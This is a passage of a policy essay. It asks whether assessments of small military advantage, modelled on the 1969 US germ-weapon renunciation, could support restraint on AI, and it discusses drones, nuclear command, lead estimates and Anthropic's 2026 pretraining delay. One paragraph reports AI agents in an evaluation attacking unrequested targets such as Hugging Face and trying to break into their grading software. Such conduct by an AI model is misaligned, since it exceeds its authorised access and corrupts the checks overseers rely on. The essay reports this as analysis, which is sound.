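The added advantage has to be small, though not necessarily zero, compared with the drawbacks of keeping the weapon, including the harm from encouraging other states to pursue it. An adviser who exaggerates by calling the weapon useless makes the case for restraint easier to refute, because an opponent then needs only one plausible use.

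The state also needs a substitute for the weapon, as the United States had in its nuclear arsenal. A substitute limits the weapon's advantage more durably than technical failure does, because a discovery could reverse the failure. Suppose the substitute can already do nine tenths of what the weapon would do, so the discovery in the earlier example would raise A to only 2 instead of 20. Keeping the weapon would then be worth −0.4, and the state could give it up despite the uncertainty.

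Weaker states often have no substitute, so the same finding may not apply to them. A state that values the weapon at 5 would want at least 3.5 in return for giving it up. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain of this kind, in which a state that is behind agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The leader may end up much better off. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, disarmament and stability as the three main reasons states negotiate limits.

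The people who decide have to believe the finding. Suppose that scientists put A at 1 and generals put it at 5. A President who found both equally credible would use 3 and keep the weapon. He would give it up only if he were more than seven-eighths sure that the scientists were right. This may be why the scientists' advice achieved so little under Johnson, and why Laird's agreement with them mattered so much in 1969.

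Finally, a finding of small advantage leads to restraint only if rivals share it or if it holds whatever they do. Nuclear weapons made American germ weapons redundant whether or not the Soviet Union had its own. Much of the value of gas, by contrast, lay in forcing an enemy who used it to fight in protective suits too. Suppose that a weapon is worth 5 against a rival who has it but only 1 against a rival who does not. A state should give it up if the rival does and keep it if the rival keeps it. This is a trust dilemma, in which neither side wants to cheat but each fears being the only one to disarm. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligent AI has this structure because the race itself would endanger both sides. A finding of small advantage would not be enough to end such a standoff, because each state would also need to know what the other was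 doing.

A state will find it difficult to convince a rival that a weapon offers little advantage, because a state that benefits when others disarm has a motive to call the weapon useless even if it is not. Giving up the weapon is better evidence than calling it useless. In the model, a state that valued the weapon at 5 would not give it up alone, so a rival who believes the renunciation is real can infer that the state puts A below 1.5.

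## Whether such findings could ease restraint on AI

AI is a much broader category than germ weapons. It includes both drone guidance software and frontier models, the most capable general systems, which can write programs, advise scientists and work for hours unsupervised. A finding that AI offers little military advantage might be right about one use and wrong about another, so anyone applying the conditions for restraint has to consider each use separately.

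### What writers on AI have learned from older weapons

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to control weapons from ancient times to the present. They found that a weapon's military value matters most in whether states want a limit, although states also weigh how horrible the weapon seems. Most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, which fits Nixon's decision. But Scharre and Lamberth think it is too simple to conclude that states will ban only useless weapons. Most states have refrained from using gas, for example, despite its value in battle.

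They also describe a second American renunciation that followed the pattern of 1969. In 1972 the United States unilaterally gave up any hostile use of techniques for changing the environment, and a treaty against such warfare followed in 1977. The techniques were mostly speculative, so the country probably lost even less than it had by giving up biological weapons.

Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military AI infeasible. "No AI" would be a much vaguer rule than "no gas", and they compared it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They also warned that armed forces that see AI as "game-changing" will be reluctant to rule out any use of it, even where the hype is wrong. They expected experience to bring these beliefs closer to reality. But they wrote in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and governments' experience with AI since then has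 mostly raised their expectations of it.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that the limited strategic value of biological weapons made restraint easier, and rates the value of AI as "extreme". He compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control on eight dimensions and judges AI harder to control on most of them. He may be right, but the comparison depends on his own ratings. Proof-checking software has confirmed his theorems, but they show only that everyone will race if racing benefits them more than restraint, whatever the others do. An assessment of AI's advantage would have to determine whether it does.

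*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the Biological Weapons Convention's verification problems parallel those of AI, and that an agreement on military AI without credible checks might do little for security. The Soviet Union's violation of the convention supports this concern. But the Soviet Union cheated because its leaders had come to value the weapons, and verification would matter less for a use of AI that no government values.

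### Armed drones and nuclear command

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Dasdan points to the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides rapidly built and used more drones despite international talks on limits. A drone with a human pilot depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam, so software that can finish an attack without the pilot is valuable to both armies. A finding that autonomous weapons in general offer little military advantage is therefore unlikely, and soldiers would not believe it.

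Military testers might be able to reach a narrower finding by measuring how much an army would lose under one particular rule. Scharre and Lamberth think the ban on permanently blinding lasers worked partly because it restricted armies so little, since they can still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily. A similar rule for AI might ban small drones that hunt people without supervision but let armies use autonomy against missiles or vehicles.

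Checking compliance would still be difficult. A drone with the forbidden software looks the same as one without it, and its owner can update the software after inspectors leave. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could instead ban all small armed drones, which would be easier to check. But armies would have to give up far more, and a finding about autonomy alone would no longer justify the ban.

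Nuclear command is the best candidate for a finding like the one in 1969. Letting software decide whether to launch would save a few minutes at most. A country with missile submarines at sea does not need those minutes, because it can retaliate later, and a software error could destroy the country. It therefore makes sense to keep a person in charge whatever the rival does. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither seems to have given up anything he wanted.

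Scharre and Lamberth note that a rival probably could not see whether a government had limited AI in its nuclear command. This matters less than usual because a government has little reason to cheat on a promise not to endanger itself.

The argument is weaker for a state with a few vulnerable nuclear weapons. Its leaders may fear dying before they can order retaliation, and so may want a system that works without them. The argument also has little bearing on AI that sorts warnings of attack or suggests targets. Speed is more valuable for these tasks, and a mistake could still mislead the person in charge.

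### The dispute over a decisive lead

People disagree widely about how large an advantage general frontier models would give. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that sufficiently advanced AI would give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage", through new weapons and other technologies, and that the owner might keep its lead indefinitely. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". His view that AI could make nuclear weapons redundant reverses the argument of 1969, when Nixon's advisers thought nuclear weapons made biological weapons redundant.

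Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors share much of this expectation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but they think it could produce restraint. AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattack and other sabotage, so a state that sought a monopoly would have to expect its rivals to disable its project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each state holds back because the advantage is so large that its rivals would not tolerate it.

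*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as more promising than racing, but finds it implausible that deterrence could halt AI progress permanently. If companies learned to protect their projects from sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which the paper describes as "a dangerously unstable situation". Restraint based on a finding that AGI offers little advantage would avoid this danger, because nobody would have a reason to attack.

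On the other side, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects arrive gradually, as organisations learn to use it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens replies that the effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. The more serious limitation for a government is that Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, so it is not a finding about military utility, although people might be tempted to use it as one.

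In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) does address the military question. He asks which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. These are the right questions, and they are similar to those Kissinger's staff asked about biological weapons. But Bauschard also accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. Even someone who doubts that AI will bring domination may therefore think the advantage is too large for one country to give up alone.

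### Testing the two views

The lead appears to be short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

A short lead seems to favour those who expect modest gains, but the lead does not disappear if armed forces take years to adopt new models. If one country is nine months ahead and both countries take two years to put a new model to military use, the leader still gets nine months of superiority, only two years later. The importance of that lead depends on what the country could do in those nine months, which is probably not very much against an enemy with a secure nuclear arsenal, unless AI can defeat that arsenal.

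The best evidence for the other view is the speed of research. Models now do original work in mathematics and biology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If research went five times as fast, a nine-month lead would be worth 45 months of progress at the old pace, so a lead can grow in capability without getting longer. It is still very uncertain how much military power the extra capability would bring.

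Amodei also describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that, during an evaluation, carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to break into the software that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

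If he is right, this is evidence of destructive power more than of military utility. A commander has little use for a weapon that chooses its own targets, and Nixon's advisers made the same complaint about germs that might spread. But the comparison probably won't hold for long. Part of the uncertainty about lethal germs was permanent because nobody could ethically test them on people. AI companies test their models constantly and are trying hard to make them do what people ask. Success would make the models safer but also more effective as weapons. A finding that AI offers only a small advantage because it is unreliable could be out of date within a year.

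### Cheap models and weaker attackers

Meselson argued that the strongest country had the most to lose from a cheap weapon, and that its own programme helped others to get one. The first point applies well to AI. Amodei considers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism a serious risk. A strong country already employs skilled people to break into computers, so cheap models that could do this would help weaker attackers more. The strong country also has more networks for them to attack.

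The second half is partly true. If other developers catch up within 6 to 12 months, what a leading company builds this year will soon be available more cheaply, and slowing the leader would probably slow attackers too. But a better model also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses first, whereas American germ weapons never protected Americans from disease. oliviahelens argues that the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

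The argument about weaker states therefore gives leading countries a good reason to protect their models from theft and keep the most dangerous abilities out of public releases, but a much weaker reason to stop their own work. The case for stopping is stronger for abilities with little defensive use, such as designing new pathogens, because a leading country could forgo them and lose almost nothing.

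Scharre and Lamberth describe how popes banned the use of the crossbow against Christians in 1097 and again in 1139, most plausibly because it let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight. The ban failed completely. Rulers who disliked the crossbow still hired men who could use it, because it was effective. The strong had Meselson's motive for restraint, which was to suppress an equaliser, but they were not willing to give up the crossbow themselves.

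In this respect, AI looks more like the crossbow than anthrax. But governments have one means of control that the popes lacked, because frontier models need specialised chips and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Scharre and Lamberth think controls on these chips could help limit the spread of AI. But they warn that a country cut off from a vital technology will work harder to make its own, and that more efficient methods reduce the number of chips a model needs.

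### How AI differs from germ weapons in 1969

The most obvious difference is that frontier AI has civilian value, whereas Nixon gave up a small programme that earned nothing. A government could learn that frontier models were worthless to its army and still want them for its economy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The figure is promotional, but even a small fraction of it would outweigh most findings about military utility.

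The best reply is that biology had civilian value too. The Biological Weapons Convention still allowed medical work because it banned purposes rather than organisms. A similar rule could cover AI systems trained specifically for a forbidden military use. It would work less well for general models, because a user can switch one from repairing software to attacking it just by changing the instructions, whereas a vaccine plant must be converted before it can make weapons.

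The United States also had a substitute for germ weapons, whereas frontier AI has only partial substitutes. One is a nuclear arsenal, which deters invasion even by a country with better models, as long as AI cannot find missile submarines or disable the systems that command them. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore the most important one to test, and specialists in submarines and missile warning could test it without settling every argument about AI. Existing models are another partial substitute, because a country that paused at the present level would keep the benefits it already had and lose only what newer models might add.

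AI also changes much faster than germ weapons did. Johnson's science advisers reported in 1966, and their judgement was still usable three years later. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable. By September he was arguing that companies must slow down. He still opposes a pause and may not see a contradiction, but his emphasis changed in only eight months.

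Governments could respond by repeating their assessments often and making agreements they can revise. The Convention is a poor model for this because it has no end date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no party has ever used its right to withdraw at three months' notice. Governments that wanted the weapons stayed in and cheated, which suggests that an easy exit from an AI agreement would not by itself prevent cheating. Three months' notice would still be a useful warning in AI, where the American lead over China is six to twelve months.

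The last difference is in the assessors' incentives. The scientists who advised Nixon gained nothing by calling germ weapons useless, but the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them and have reason to make them sound powerful. Ovchinnikov likewise promised the Soviet leaders new weapons partly to get money for biology. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

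Amodei's September plan partly addresses this. It begins with outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, who would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. But the evaluators are meant to check safety practices and whether models behave as intended, and nobody has asked them to estimate what a six-month lead is worth to a government.

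The value of AI therefore remains largely a matter of assertion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well. Bauschard makes a similar complaint about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Both claims are important to the case against a pause, and neither has had a review comparable to the interagency review of 1969.

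### Restraint in the autumn of 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The company delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, no incident had prompted the delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development enough to be safe because he thinks it is dangerous. He does not claim that the next model would bring little advantage. He calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to slow down while still staying ahead of them.

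The small advantage may also have mattered because the step seems to have set Anthropic back only a little. Although six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China, Anthropic's research continued during that time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much different steps would delay progress.

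| Step | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months before AI research is fully automated |

Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low, and all of them are very uncertain. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that companies observe them throughout. A delay of two or three days is less than 2 per cent of a six-month lead. The announcement shows that a company can respond to danger by taking a step that gives up little. It is weak evidence that a company would give up a large advantage, just as Nixon's decision is weak evidence that he would have given up weapons he wanted.

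Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. His plan is for a technology that offers a large advantage, and unlike Nixon's decision, it depends on what a rival does.

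Danger can justify holding back alone when a country believes that its own system is likely to escape its control and harm its own people. Building the system is then a mistake even if a rival goes ahead. But if the main fear is that someone will build a dangerous system, holding back alone removes only part of the risk. Amodei has both fears, which may be why he favours slowing down but not stopping.

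President Donald Trump and six AI companies agreed to less in the White House accord they signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the agreement includes protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, and that Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

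So the accord was also motivated by danger, and it restricted careless practices without limiting capability. It therefore resembles a safety code for nuclear power stations more than a renunciation. The government that signed it plainly believed that AI offered a large advantage.

Relations with China followed a similar pattern. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Less than a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The incident channel is useful because it doesn't require either side to give anything up, which is probably why they could agree on it.

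### What an assessment would have to show

A useful assessment would have to compare a new AI system with what a country already has, including its nuclear weapons and existing AI models. It would also have to name the use. Officers and engineers can examine the claim that automatic launch adds nothing to the deterrent of a country with missile submarines, but "frontier AI offers little advantage" is too broad for anyone to test.

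The finding would also have to account for unlikely outcomes. In the last section's model, a small chance of a much more valuable weapon was enough to justify keeping a weak one. If an expert panel were highly confident that a lead in AI would bring only modest gains, but left a 5 per cent chance that it could defeat a nuclear deterrent, most governments would act on that chance. An assessment could still help by showing which developments would have to come first, so that a government could hold back and watch for them.

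No existing group could make such an assessment credibly on its own. Evaluators at AI companies can learn what the models do, but they don't know how an army would use them. Military planners lack the evaluators' knowledge of the models and may want the systems for themselves. Laird was the most persuasive voice in 1969 because his own department held the weapons. The nearest equivalent today would be an armed service reporting that an AI system it had bought added little, or a company admitting that its lead in AI had brought its government no military benefit.

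Rivals would also need a reason to believe the finding. The United Nations experts of 1969 came from both sides of the Cold War, which made their unanimous report harder to dismiss as propaganda. American and Chinese specialists could try a similar joint assessment of AI in nuclear launch decisions, which both governments have already said humans should control. A joint assessment of frontier models would be much harder, since an honest comparison would reveal how far ahead one side was.

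An assessment might also find that the advantage is large, which would work against restraint. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that he could not see how to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, citing AI's "incredible economic and military value" and the lack of any way to enforce a deal. An official finding of such value would encourage other governments to race. It might also encourage sabotage, as *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts. Ovchinnikov's promises encouraged Moscow in a similar way, long before anyone could show results.

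Restraint is possible even when a weapon offers a large advantage. Scharre and Lamberth find that states often hold back from an effective weapon because they fear that a rival will respond in kind, and each then needs some way to see what the other is doing. They also describe a rarer case, in which Japan's rulers, having ended a long period of civil war, let gun-making dwindle for about 250 years from the early 1600s without any such mutual restraint. When an American naval squadron arrived in 1853, its guns fired 64-pound shot, while Japan's coastal cannon fired shot of six to eight pounds. The United States and China are too close in AI for either to hold back alone for long, so restraint on a valuable use would have to be mutual.

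A government that wants restraint takes a risk if it commissions a broad study of what a lead in AI is worth, because the study could find that a lead is valuable. The risk is much smaller with a narrow question, such as whether to use AI in nuclear launch decisions, because the likely answer favours restraint and each country can act on it alone.
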